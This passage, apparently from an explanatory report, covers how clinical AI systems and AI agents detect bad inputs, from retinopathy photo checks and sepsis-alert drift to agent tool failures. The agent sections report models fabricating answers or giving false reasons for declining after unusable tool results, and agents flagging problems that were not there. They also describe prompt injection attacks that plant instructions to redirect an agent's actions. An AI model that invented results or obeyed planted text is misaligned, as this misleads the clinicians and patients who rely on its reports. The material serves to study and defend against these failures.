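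Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or time off work. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they saw no disease in a rejected photograph, and they sometimes spent time retaking or editing it. Slow internet connections also held up the queue, because the software ran on remote servers. One nurse said her clinic had screened only 10 patients in the first two hours of a morning.

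The check worked as intended, since software should not diagnose from a photograph it can't read. But the clinics had no quick way to deal with a rejection. Google's team responded by working with local staff on new procedures, such as training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger Thai trial, which ran until March 2020, where specialists reviewed every image as a safety measure. The trial referred 2,412 of 7,651 patients (31.5%), and unreadable images were one of four reasons for referral.

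### Retakes, dilation and referral in IDx-DR

IDx-DR, another program for detecting diabetic retinopathy, also rejects poor photographs. The FDA authorised it in April 2018 through the De Novo process, a route for new types of low- or moderate-risk device. The agency's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, describes in detail what happens after a rejection.

The operator takes two photographs of each eye with one specified camera model. If the software can't analyse them, it gives feedback on their quality, and the operator tries again. Eye drops can widen the patient's pupils if necessary. If there is still no result, the label requires the clinic to retest the patient immediately or refer them to an eye specialist.

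The company tested this procedure on 900 people at 10 primary care sites. None of the operators had photographed eyes before, and each had four hours of training. Only 64.7% of participants completed the photographs at the first attempt, and 19.7% needed three retries. Almost a quarter got a result only after eye drops. By the end, about 4% still had none (the FDA's summary gives the number as 33 in one place and 38 in another). If the clinics had sent people away after one failed attempt, more than a third would have left without a result.

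IDx-DR's routine use has been encouraging. Seminara's *Reliable AI System for DR Screening* summarises a 2022 review of 1,052 patients at the Mayo Clinic that found excellent image quality and no missed cases. These figures aren't strictly comparable with those from Thailand, which count images instead of patients and come from busier clinics.

Each retake gives the check another chance to accept a photograph that it should reject. If it wrongly accepts 10% of unreadable sets and an operator makes four attempts without improving anything, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Feedback on what to change reduces this risk. The check's results can also vary for the same eyes. In a separate test, operators photographed 24 people ten times each, and the software rejected five of the 240 sets, all from one person, whose photographs therefore passed only half the time.

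In the trial, 10 of the 38 participants whose images were rejected as too poor (26%) had more than mild retinopathy, about the same share as among the rest. The Thai nurses may have been right that most rejected photographs showed healthy eyes, but a clinic that treated a rejection as a negative result would miss many patients with retinopathy. FDA's summary warns that patients who get no result even after eye drops may have retinopathy that threatens their sight, or a cataract, a clouding of the lens that blocks the camera's view.

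IDx-DR depends on the operator to keep out some other bad inputs. The label tells users not to submit photographs from another camera, scanned pictures or images of anything other than the retina. FDA listed an operator's failure to supply adequate images as a risk of the device and relied on labelling, training and user testing to control that risk.

### Checks that are too strict or too lenient

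More recent data from India show how much the choice of threshold matters. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) used photographs taken at 45 sites between 2019 and 2023 to evaluate the system that Google had tested in Thailand. The system has a separate model for image quality, which acts as a gatekeeper. This model rejected 947 of 4,537 photographs (20.9%), while ophthalmologists considered only 596 (13.1%) unreadable. At least 351 of the rejected photographs (37%) were therefore ones the ophthalmologists could read.

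Its developers had chosen a strict threshold so that the disease-detection model would receive better images. This probably contributed to that model's accuracy. On readable photographs, it detected 97% of severe cases and graded the rest as moderate, so those patients were still referred. The strict threshold mainly disadvantaged older patients. The system rejected 32.5% of photographs from people over 60 and 14.9% of those from younger patients, apparently in part because cataracts are more common with age. The Indian clinics did have a procedure for rejections. They took up to three photographs of each eye, used eye drops if none was readable, and referred the patient if that failed too.

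In another Indian programme, the software had the opposite problem and rejected too few unreadable eyes. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a health centre in rural Punjab that used a different company's software in 2022. To prepare, the team sealed the windows of a room to keep it dark, had patients sit there for at least two minutes so that their pupils would widen, and trained the staff for 15 days. Human graders still found 50 of 686 eyes unreadable, including 21 with cataracts. The software rejected only four of the 50 and gave the other 46 a result. Most of those results were probably negative, since the software found retinopathy in only 18% of all the eyes it accepted.

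The table shows how far software and human graders can disagree. The last row comes from a study cited in *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 review of retinopathy screening.

| Study | Unreadable according to the software | Unreadable according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Brant and colleagues | 20.9% | 13.1% |
| Duggal and colleagues | 0.6% | 7.3% |
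| Study cited in the review | 36% | 16% |

A hospital can't choose a threshold from these numbers alone, because it also needs to know what happens to the patients it refers. In Punjab, the programme referred 64 people. Researchers reached 28 of them a month later, and only nine had followed the advice. Five of those nine had gone to a facility without eye care. The most common reason for not going was the harvest. A strict check that sends patients elsewhere may therefore leave many of them without an examination.

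A check can be much stricter when rejected patients lose little. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* (Chatterjee, Duda and colleagues, 2024) describes software at the University of Pennsylvania that looks for excess liver fat on CT scans ordered for other reasons. Over 60 days, fixed rules on image slice thickness rejected 1,706 of the 2,697 scans that reached the server, or 63%. A radiologist read every scan anyway, so a rejection only meant that the report lacked an extra measurement.

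That pipeline finished analysing the other 991 scans, but network errors, which no input check could catch, stopped 207 of the results from reaching the radiologists. A lost result would probably look the same to a radiologist as a rejected scan, since both leave the measurement blank. The researchers found the losses by following each scan through the system's logs.

### A sepsis alert during the pandemic

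In April 2020, the University of Michigan hospital's committee for clinical AI switched off a model that alerts staff to patients who may have sepsis, because it was producing spurious alerts, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021). The model came from Epic Systems, a maker of health record software. COVID-19 had brought in many patients whose fevers came from a virus, so a fever was no longer such a good sign of bacterial sepsis. The inputs were correct but no longer meant the same thing, a kind of drift called concept shift.

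A Michigan hospital paused its sepsis alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported too many alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later checked this against data from Michigan and three other health systems in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it.

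Part of this increase occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But the loss of healthier patients could not on its own have raised the total number of alerts, which rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 per day, while the number of patients fell by 35%. Wong and colleagues did not measure how many of the alerts were correct, so the description of them as spurious rests on the judgement of the clinicians at Michigan.

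Checking individual records would not have helped, because the change was visible only across many patients. Each temperature was correct and within the usual limits, and a detector that compared records with the training data would not have flagged a feverish patient with a fast pulse as unusual. In the eight weeks before the first case, the share of patients with an alert stayed between 8.5% and 9.6%. A control chart like those the FDA team used for images, with limits based on those weeks, would have raised an alarm at about 10.3%. The share reached 10.6% in the second week after the virus arrived, so the alarm would have come one to two weeks before Michigan acted. But a single hospital's figures vary more than the pooled ones, so its chart might have raised the alarm later.

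Switching off the model also stopped its warnings about patients who did have bacterial sepsis. A nurse can correct a single wrong record and leave the system running for everyone else. With drift, there may be no wrong record to correct, and someone has to decide whether to keep using the model.

Researchers have since tested ways to detect such changes automatically. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for a model that predicts deaths in hospital, tested on records from seven hospitals in Toronto. The monitor compares the model's outputs over the latest 14 days with its outputs on earlier data, so it can detect a shift before hospitals know which patients died. It detected one in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19. Retraining the model after such alarms improved its performance during the pandemic.

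The monitor also detected shifts when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests. For patients with lung disease, the model's AUROC fell by 0.12. But the monitor found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for heart damage, a change that staff might have expected to matter more. The researchers ran the monitor on old records, so they did not learn how staff would have responded to its alarms.

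Some drift has a technical cause that engineers can correct. In *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues cite an intensive care model whose accuracy dropped suddenly when a hospital replaced its data software. The new software recorded the same measurements slightly differently. Changing how the model received its inputs solved the problem, so there was no need to switch it off.

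### Chest X-rays at Phu Tho General Hospital

An AI system for detecting abnormal chest X-rays performed much worse than expected at a Vietnamese hospital that had two input checks in place. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) describes the installation of the system, VinDr-CXR, at Phu Tho General Hospital and compares its answers with radiologists' reports on 6,285 examinations from the last two months of 2020. Its F1 score for detecting abnormal X-rays fell from 0.831 in development to 0.653 at the hospital, where its sensitivity was 68.6% and its specificity was 83.9%.

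One input check was a rule that read the labels in each image file and accepted only chest X-rays. The other was a gatekeeper model that accepted only the standard frontal view. The developers had trained it partly on images of other body parts that had passed the first check because they were mislabeled. On test images from before the deployment, the gatekeeper had an F1 score of 0.98. Nguyen and colleagues warn that it might do worse in a new hospital and needs to be evaluated there.

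The researchers offer several possible explanations for the system's lower score at the Phu Tho hospital, and an input check would have done little about most of them. One is that only 27.9% of the hospital's X-rays were abnormal, compared with 48.4% of the training images. F1 tends to fall when abnormal cases are rarer, even if the model reads each image equally well. At the sensitivity and specificity measured at Phu Tho, in a set of 1,000 X-rays with the training mix, the system would find 332 of the 484 abnormal X-rays and wrongly flag 83 of the 516 normal ones, which gives an F1 of 0.74. If the development test had the same mix as the training images, the change in mix caused about half of the fall in F1 from 0.831 on that test to 0.653 at the hospital. This change didn't make any single image bad, so an input check would have had nothing to reject. A monitor that tracked the share of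 abnormal answers could have revealed the difference, but not whether the answers were right.

Many of the abnormal X-rays that the system missed showed broken ribs or collarbones. Only 0.46% of the training images had such fractures, so the model had little chance to learn what they look like. These X-rays were ordinary frontal chest images, so both checks correctly accepted them. A detector inside the model might have done no better, because the model had little training on fractures and a thin fracture line changes little in an image. A rule that sent patients with a recent injury straight to a radiologist could have helped in some cases, if the request for the X-ray mentioned the injury.

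Differences in equipment are another possible cause. The training images came from two types of X-ray equipment and the hospital used only one of them, so a rule that rejected unfamiliar types would have accepted every image. Comparing image features might have revealed finer differences in scanners and settings, but Nguyen and colleagues did not measure the effect of those differences.

The radiologists may also have had clinical information that the system did not receive. If so, the missing input was the patient's history, which the system was not designed to accept. A completeness check would not have caught this, because it can only detect an empty field if the field exists.

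Some of the system's apparent errors may have been labeling errors. The researchers counted a report as normal only if it contained standard phrases for all four regions of the chest. If a radiologist described a healthy chest in other words, the report counted as abnormal, and the system's correct answer was scored as a miss. Nobody has estimated how often this happened.

Comparison with the reports exposed the problem, which neither the input checks nor the model had flagged. The system's answers did not affect patients' care during the test, so its mistakes harmed nobody. Finlayson and colleagues recommend this kind of trial, in which a model runs silently at a new hospital before clinicians see its output.

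### Incident reports and failures that nobody sees

Regulators' incident reports often lack the detail needed to tell whether a bad input caused harm. FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* page for retinopathy detection devices lists one adverse event report, from 2025. It records raised eye pressure and glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, but gives no cause. A poor photograph may have contributed, or the device may have worked correctly on a patient whose illness it was never meant to detect. IDx-DR, for example, does not screen for glaucoma, according to its label.

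A single report is also weak evidence that such devices rarely fail. Clinics rarely used them until recently. Brant and colleagues cite a database covering 107 million US patients in which the billing code for AI eye screening appeared only 3,440 times between 2019 and 2023. Retinopathy also develops slowly, so a patient with a false negative result may not lose sight for years, and by then nobody may connect the loss to the photograph. In the Pennsylvania weight cases, staff could often find the wrong number in the record afterwards, but when software accepts an unreadable photograph, the result looks like any other.

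People are more likely to hear about a check that wrongly rejects an image than one that wrongly accepts it. The nurse and the patient notice a wrong rejection at once, and in Thailand they complained to researchers on site. The clinic carries on as usual after a wrong acceptance, and the 46 unreadable eyes in Punjab were found only because human graders had looked at every photograph. Published accounts therefore probably overrepresent overly strict checks, and a hospital that relied on them might loosen its own checks too far.

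The same bias makes it hard to use these cases to choose between model-level and system-level detection. People discovered the drift in Michigan and the poor results in Phu Tho, which seems to favour checks outside the model. But if a model flags a bad input and a nurse corrects it, there is no failure to investigate and nobody writes a paper about it, so these cases can't show how often that happens.

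These cases show more clearly what a hospital needs besides detection. IDx-DR and Google's software both rejected poor photographs, but the IDx-DR trial had retakes, eye drops and a referral rule ready, and few patients left without a result. The Michigan hospital could act on the nurses' complaints because a committee had the authority to switch the model off. These arrangements would still have been necessary if the models had been better at detecting bad inputs.

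To find out what a check misses, a hospital has to examine inputs that the check accepted. Google's Indian programme did this by drawing about 400 random images each quarter from all uses of the software and having three ophthalmologists grade each one. If 1% of accepted images are unreadable, a random sample of 400 will contain about four unreadable images and has a less than 2% chance of containing none.

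## How AI agents divide the checking between model and scaffold

An AI agent keeps receiving inputs while it works, unlike an eye-screening program, which receives a photograph, gives a result and stops. This is because the agent calls tools, such as a database search or an ordering system, and uses what each one returns to choose its next step. A bad input can therefore arrive at any step, and the agent may copy it into a note or an order that it treats as fact in later steps.

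The risk grows with the number of calls. If 1% of tool results are wrong and the errors are unrelated, an agent that makes 20 calls has an 18% chance of receiving at least one wrong result. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) lists compounding errors across a workflow as one reason an agent may take consequential actions that nobody intended.

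Either the model or its scaffold can check these results. The scaffold is the software around a language model that supplies its inputs, runs its tools and limits its actions, so a check in the scaffold is system-level detection.

### An allergy query that returns nothing

Suppose a doctor asks an agent to order an antibiotic for a patient. The agent queries the hospital record for allergies, but the query times out, and the tool's code returns an empty list to avoid a crash. The agent reads this as "no allergies", writes that in its summary and orders amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, which the patient is allergic to. If the agent then checks the order against its summary, it finds no conflict.

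Even a successful query might not justify the agent's conclusion. Oracle's *AllergyIntolerance REST Endpoints* documents a hospital-record interface that is not yet in production. In that interface, an empty response means that nobody has asked about allergies, and "no known allergy" has its own code. The interface follows FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records. SMART Health IT's *How does FHIR express uncertainty and negation?* explains that FHIR also lets software attach a reason to an empty list. The reasons in bcl-lab's copy of the code list include "not asked", "unavailable" and "information withheld".

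The scaffold's remedy is a typed response, which requires the tool to state what kind of result it is returning:

| Status | What the tool returns | What the scaffold does |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | A list of allergies | Compares the drug with the list |
| None known | The code for no known allergy | Lets the order proceed |
| Not asked | No list | Blocks the order until someone asks the patient |
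| Query failed | An error and no list | Retries, then blocks the order |

The ordering tool has to enforce these statuses by refusing orders even if the agent ignores the error. Retrying solves many brief faults. If 5% of queries time out at random, the chance of three in a row timing out is 1 in 8,000. During an outage all three will probably fail, so the scaffold also needs a rule for when to stop retrying. *Bench2Robust* (2026), a test of how agents recover from tool failures, treats escalation as the correct behaviour when every route to the answer is blocked.

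An agent can safely repeat a query, but if it repeats an order, it may place the order twice. In *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (2026), Zhan, Zeng and colleagues tested agents that read and write entries in a simulated hospital record. In 60 cases, the record system saved an entry but told the agent that the outcome was unknown. With one model, Qwen3-8B, automatic retries created 51 duplicate entries. A guard that checked for the new entry before retrying created no duplicates.

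The model could catch the error by noticing that the empty list doesn't fit the rest of the record. For example, an old letter might mention a rash after penicillin. The agent could then check the pharmacy's records or ask the doctor. This could also work when the query succeeded but someone had forgotten to record the allergy, which a typed response would not reveal. However, an empty list is often correct, and the tool's code has removed the evidence of the timeout. If nothing else in the record suggests an allergy, the model has no particular reason to doubt the list.

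### How often agents notice a failed tool

Agents respond much better to a failure when the tool reports it. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, for facts that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance or a patient's haemoglobin level. They made the model call the tool, then gave it an unusable result. In the 172 cases where the result had an error status, the model never invented an answer. In another 516 cases, the tool reported success but returned nothing usable. In 97 of these (19%), the model gave an answer that the result did not support or a false reason for declining.

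The rate was 45% when the tool replaced the value with a "redacted" marker and 8% when it returned an empty result. These counts include replies that repeated an unusable placeholder as if it were the answer, which would mislead few people. But the 8% may be too low for the allergy example. An empty result for an account balance is clearly a fault because every account has a balance, whereas an empty result for allergies can look normal because many patients have none.

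In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six models on longer tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. When a tool returned an explicit error, the agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing, they did so in 58.8%. An allergy list missing its penicillin entry would be a fault of this kind. The agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked correctly, so part of the 58.8% may reflect a general tendency to report problems.

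The two experiments also tested instructions for the model, with different results. Sethi and colleagues required the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" before answering and told it which results counted as failures. This reduced false answers from 97 to 6. Kraishan told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly whether each result was what they expected, and their detection rate for wrong values hardly changed, going from 60.6% to 59.6%.

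The difference probably comes from the faults as well as the wording. Once a model has a reason to look, it can see that a redacted or unreadable value is unusable, but it can't tell just by looking that a plausible number is wrong. The status line's success therefore doesn't show that it would help with a wrong weight or an incomplete allergy list. Sethi and colleagues also tested only unusable results, so they didn't measure how often the instruction would lead a model to reject a good one.

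### A guard between the agent and its tools

The judges and rules that together caught 97% of the planted faults in Ghafouri's experiment examined finished runs. A guard in the scaffold can instead check each result before the agent uses it. Zhan and colleagues built one that confirms that a record belongs to the right patient, fetches any remaining pages of a long result and selects final laboratory values over preliminary ones. They compared it with a written checklist of similar checks for the agent to make itself. The table shows how often three models completed tasks correctly, without forbidden changes to the record, when a tool misbehaved.

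| Model | No guard | Written checklist | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.8% | 51.2% | 71.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 49.0% | 59.9% | 79.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 70.0% | 69.4% | 92.2% |

The guard did clearly better than the checklist with all three models, but not with a fourth, Llama 3.1 8B. These are small models, and a stronger one might follow the checklist better. On separate questions that involved only reading records, the guard showed no clear advantage over the checklist with any of the four.

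The guard also caused failures. On one set of tasks, it lowered Qwen3.5-9B's successes from 481 to 297 out of 732. The researchers traced the drop to the guard replacing the tool's detailed error messages with general ones, after which the agent kept sending invalid requests. In another test, a new entry took a moment to become visible in the record. The guard treated it as missing, and all four models failed in all 60 cases.

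Other parts of a scaffold can introduce bad inputs even when the underlying data is sound. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a document search that examined only the first million characters of a text but reported "Searched the FULL text" when it found nothing. It missed one search term that began at character 1,000,072. Another tool reported finding 20 documents from 1920 when the archive held 4,772, because it never fetched more than 20. A model might suspect a limit from the round number, but it couldn't know how much was missing. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) proposes that each result record whether it is complete, so that later checks don't treat one page of results as the full set.

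Such errors are easy to find in scientific tools. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) examined 15 biomedical databases and similar resources that agents can use, and confirmed 91 cases in which a call appeared to succeed but lost information or functions. They traced 52 to the interfaces that the resources provide for other software and 25 to the code connecting those interfaces to the agent. A developer who relies on the scaffold to check the model therefore also has to check the scaffold. The researchers chose resources with suspected faults, so their numbers don't show how common such failures are.

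### What developers' documentation asks for

The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools, assigns much of this checking to software. The program that provides a tool must validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. The program that runs the model should validate results before the model sees them, set time limits and keep a log. If a tool publishes an output schema, a formal description of the fields and types it returns, its results must follow that schema.

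Schema validation might not catch the false allergy result, because an empty list is valid if the schema requires only a list of allergies. It would help only if the schema also required a status such as "none known" or "query failed". The protocol has an error flag that could report the timeout, but the tool's code has to set it.

Developers also use input classifiers to look for suspicious text before an agent acts on it. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* lists protecting user input and being careful with tool calls as two important considerations for chat systems. A classifier can miss text that looks like an ordinary request. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, so recognising malicious strings is only part of the problem.

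Limited permissions reduce the harm from an input that passes every check. An agent that can draft a prescription but not sign it can't give a patient penicillin on its own. Permissions are especially useful because a failed tool can change what an agent does next. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (Xu and Pedersen, 2026) found that some faults pushed agents toward actions that change stored data, even though those faults were hard to recognise from the probability of the returned text.

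Human approval is the usual safeguard for irreversible or sensitive actions. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that software ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. But approval adds little if the person relies on the same wrong information as the agent, which is why it didn't catch the alteplase error. If an allergy query fails and the screen shows "amoxicillin, no allergies", the doctor has little reason to refuse, whereas "amoxicillin, allergy query failed" would show the doctor what to check.

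Approval also has to apply to the action that the software finally carries out. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a system in which a separate program carries out each action only if it exactly matches the approved request. If the agent changes the recipient of an email after approval, the program blocks the email. However, *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that a permission system reduced the share of tasks completed with Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 8.6 percentage points, even with simulated human approval for actions that needed only a person's consent.

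Despite these recommendations, developers still leave much of the interpretation of tool results to the model. Sethi and colleagues found no instructions for handling tool failures in the standard prompts of nine frameworks for building agents. The Model Context Protocol makes output schemas optional and relies on models to correct their own requests using error messages. This works when the tool reports an error, but the main difficulty is unreported errors.

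### Training a model to ignore hidden instructions

The two designs are easiest to compare on hidden instructions, because developers have built strong versions of both. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants text in a web page, document or email that tells an agent to do something its user did not request. The text is a bad input if the agent treats it as an instruction instead of as information.

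The model-level defence is to train the model to ignore such text. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated system that searches for weaknesses in the company's browser agent before attackers can use them. OpenAI trains updated models to resist each new type of successful attack the system finds, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*.

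A model's resistance to attacks can depend heavily on the environment it works in. VentureBeat reported that in a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. It also reported that when the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 57.1% of cases even with the safeguards.

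Later models did much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. These gains did not require restricting the tasks the agent could do.

Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Real attackers also adapt to a defence, so past tests may underestimate the risk. OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved (Nolan, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, 2025).

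### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

The system-level defence prevents a hidden instruction from determining the agent's actions even if the model fails to recognise it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced the best-known design, CaMeL, which uses two language models and an interpreter, a program that carries out a plan step by step.

Suppose a doctor asks an agent to send a patient's latest blood results to the patient's family doctor. The planning model receives this request but none of the documents. It writes a short program that finds the results, looks up the family doctor's address in the hospital directory and sends the results there. A second model reads the documents and extracts the values the program needs, but it can't change the plan. A hidden instruction in a document to send the results elsewhere can't add that step, because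 the planning model never receives it.

The interpreter also tracks where each value came from and checks that origin before every tool call. A rule might allow the agent to send results to an address from the hospital directory but not to one from an incoming letter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that this layer treats the language model as a black box, so developers can use it to protect an agent without access to the model's internals.

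CaMeL controls how the agent uses information, but it doesn't check whether the information is true. If the allergy query wrongly returns an empty list, the interpreter will follow the plan's instructions for an empty list. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in a version that operates a computer through its screen. False information on the screen could not add an action to the plan, but it could lead the agent to take the wrong branch.

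The restrictions also prevent agents from completing many legitimate tasks. Newer studies have measured this on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Ma and Schmid found that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Their system, SecureClaw, completed 59 and let 0.64% of attacks succeed. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) cites results for TypeGuard, which applies similar rules, on 21 tasks in Slack, a workplace chat program. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares the rules of FIDES, a related design, with less restrictive rules based on where the data came from.

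| Design | Ordinary tasks completed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 29.9% | 70.1% without a defence |
| SecureClaw | 60.8% | 70.1% without a defence |
| TypeGuard (Slack tasks only) | 38.1% | 71.4% with its rules switched off |
| FIDES rules | 33.2% | 83.7% with AgentDojo's own defence |
| Rules based on data origin | 62.5% | 83.7% with AgentDojo's own defence |

The studies used different models and tasks, so designs can be compared directly only when they share the same comparison figure. The CaMeL and SecureClaw results also come from GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model that may be poor at writing a complete plan in advance. Even so, the results consistently show that strict separation gives strong protection but loses about half of the tasks or more, while SecureClaw and the rules based on data origin keep more of them.

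Some tasks conflict with the design. For example, if the doctor asks the agent to carry out the follow-up steps in a specialist's letter, the planning model can't write the plan without reading the letter. A person can approve the use of particular information, and *The LLMbda Calculus* found that this let the agent complete tasks the design had prevented, with a limited loss of security.

### Whether scaffolds should shrink as models improve

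The argument for smaller scaffolds is that many scaffold parts compensate for weaknesses that newer models may not have. An unneeded part adds cost and can limit what a better model can do. For example, CaMeL makes every agent plan without seeing the documents, even if the model would have ignored an instruction hidden in them. The results for Opus 5 strengthen this argument, because a hospital might reasonably prefer a small risk of attack to losing half of the agent's useful work.

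Zhan and colleagues removed the components of their guard one at a time. Removing general retries and the correction of outdated parameter names made no clear difference with any of the four models, although the rest of the guard could still recover from some of the same faults. Removing the checks on what the agent read lowered success by 7 to 16 points in the three models that had benefited most from the guard. Those models could apparently handle explicit errors with less help, but still needed it for faulty results that looked valid.

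The argument is weaker for parts that supply missing facts. If a timeout and a patient without allergies both produce an empty list, even a perfect model can't tell them apart from the list alone. It could protect the patient by checking another source every time, but a status field would show which had happened. General improvements in reasoning may not help either. Kraishan compared reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed failures 9.3 percentage points less often and recovered from them about as often.

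Limits on actions may also remain useful as models become more reliable. If an agent makes a tenth as many errors per order but a hospital gives it ten times as many orders, the number of errors stays the same. Requiring a person to approve irreversible actions can still prevent some of these errors, provided that person sees the evidence behind the order.

Better models can also make a restrictive scaffold more practical. Foerster and colleagues tested their protected agent on 109 computer tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the protection. It completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 in the best of five attempts. Changing the model that read the screen made little difference on a smaller set of tasks, but the choice of planning model mattered a lot, so they expect better reasoning models to complete more tasks within the same design. A better planner still won't complete tasks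 that the security rules forbid, such as following instructions in a letter that nobody has approved. For those, the developer has to relax the rules, involve a person or leave the task to someone else.

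## What happens after an input is flagged

Detecting a bad input helps a patient only if someone responds well to the warning, whether it came from the task model or from a separate check. Responding well is hard, partly because most of the flags raised by even an accurate check can be false alarms.

### How many flags are right

Suppose 1,000 cases include 10 bad inputs, and a check has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. On average it flags 9.5 of the bad inputs and 49.5 of the 990 good ones. That makes about 59 flags, of which 16% are right. If the false-alarm rate is 0.5% instead, the check raises about 14 flags, and 66% of them are right. The general formula is

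$$\text{share of flags that are right}=\frac{s\,p}{s\,p+f\,(1-p)}$$

where *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the share of inputs that are bad. Better sensitivity hardly changes the result. A check that caught all 10 bad inputs but kept the 5% false-alarm rate would still be right only 17% of the time. The share of bad inputs matters much more. If half the inputs in a laboratory test are bad, 95% of the original check's flags are right, so a hospital can't expect the same share in routine use.

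False alarms take up staff time. If each flag takes five minutes to resolve, staff spend almost five hours per 1,000 cases resolving flags from the check with the 5% false-alarm rate, or 31 minutes for each bad input it finds. At the 0.5% rate, they spend about eight minutes per bad input found.

Too many unhelpful alerts can also lead to alert fatigue, in which people start to dismiss all alerts. If staff act on only half of the correct flags, a check with 95% sensitivity stops fewer than five of every 10 bad inputs. A check with 80% sensitivity stops about seven if staff act on 90% of its correct flags. A hospital may therefore be safer with a check that misses more bad inputs if staff are more likely to act on its flags.

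### When to withhold an answer

Deferral means withholding an automatic answer and passing the case to a person or a safer procedure. The standard rule for when to do this goes back to Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). In terms of costs, a system should defer when

$$1-p_{\max}(x)>\frac{C_d}{C_e}$$

Here *p*ₘₐₓ is the probability of the model's most probable answer, so the left side is the chance that this answer is wrong. The cost of deferring is *C*_d, and the cost of an error is *C*_e.

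Suppose a pharmacist's review costs $20 and a wrong dose costs $1,000 on average. The system should defer to the pharmacist whenever the chance of error exceeds 2% ($20 / $1,000). If the chance of error is 3%, answering has an expected cost of 0.03 × $1,000 = $30, which is more than the review. If it is 1%, the expected cost is $10, and the system should answer. For an error that costs only $100, the threshold rises to 20%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't need an exact probability. With a threshold of 20%, the system should answer whether the chance of error is 4% or 12%, because both are below the threshold.

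*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost of deferral vary from case to case. If a delay would do $200 worth of harm to an urgent patient, the system should answer at 97% confidence. The calculation should also include the reviewer's mistakes. If the pharmacist gets 3% of deferred cases wrong, deferral costs $20 + 0.03 × $1,000 = $50, and the threshold rises from 2% to 5%.

A hospital that can't quantify the harm of an error can plot the error rate against the share of cases deferred. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) calls this graph the error-reject curve. It shows how many extra reviews the hospital would need for each reduction in errors.

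Chow's rule requires the true chance of error, but the model supplies only an estimate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when those estimates are wrong, and unfamiliar inputs can make them badly wrong. For example, the surgical-instrument model's "grasper" answers averaged 79% confidence on familiar footage and 94% on footage of pigs. With a 10% threshold for the estimated chance of error, the rule would defer a typical familiar image and answer a typical unfamiliar one, the reverse of what the hospital wants.

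Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two reasons to defer. In ambiguity rejection, the input is of a familiar kind but the model can't reliably determine the answer. In novelty rejection, the input is too unlike the training data. Chow's rule is designed for ambiguity. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) constructs a case in which the rule accepts every input although the best policy would reject them all. It then adds a term for novelty, and the system defers when

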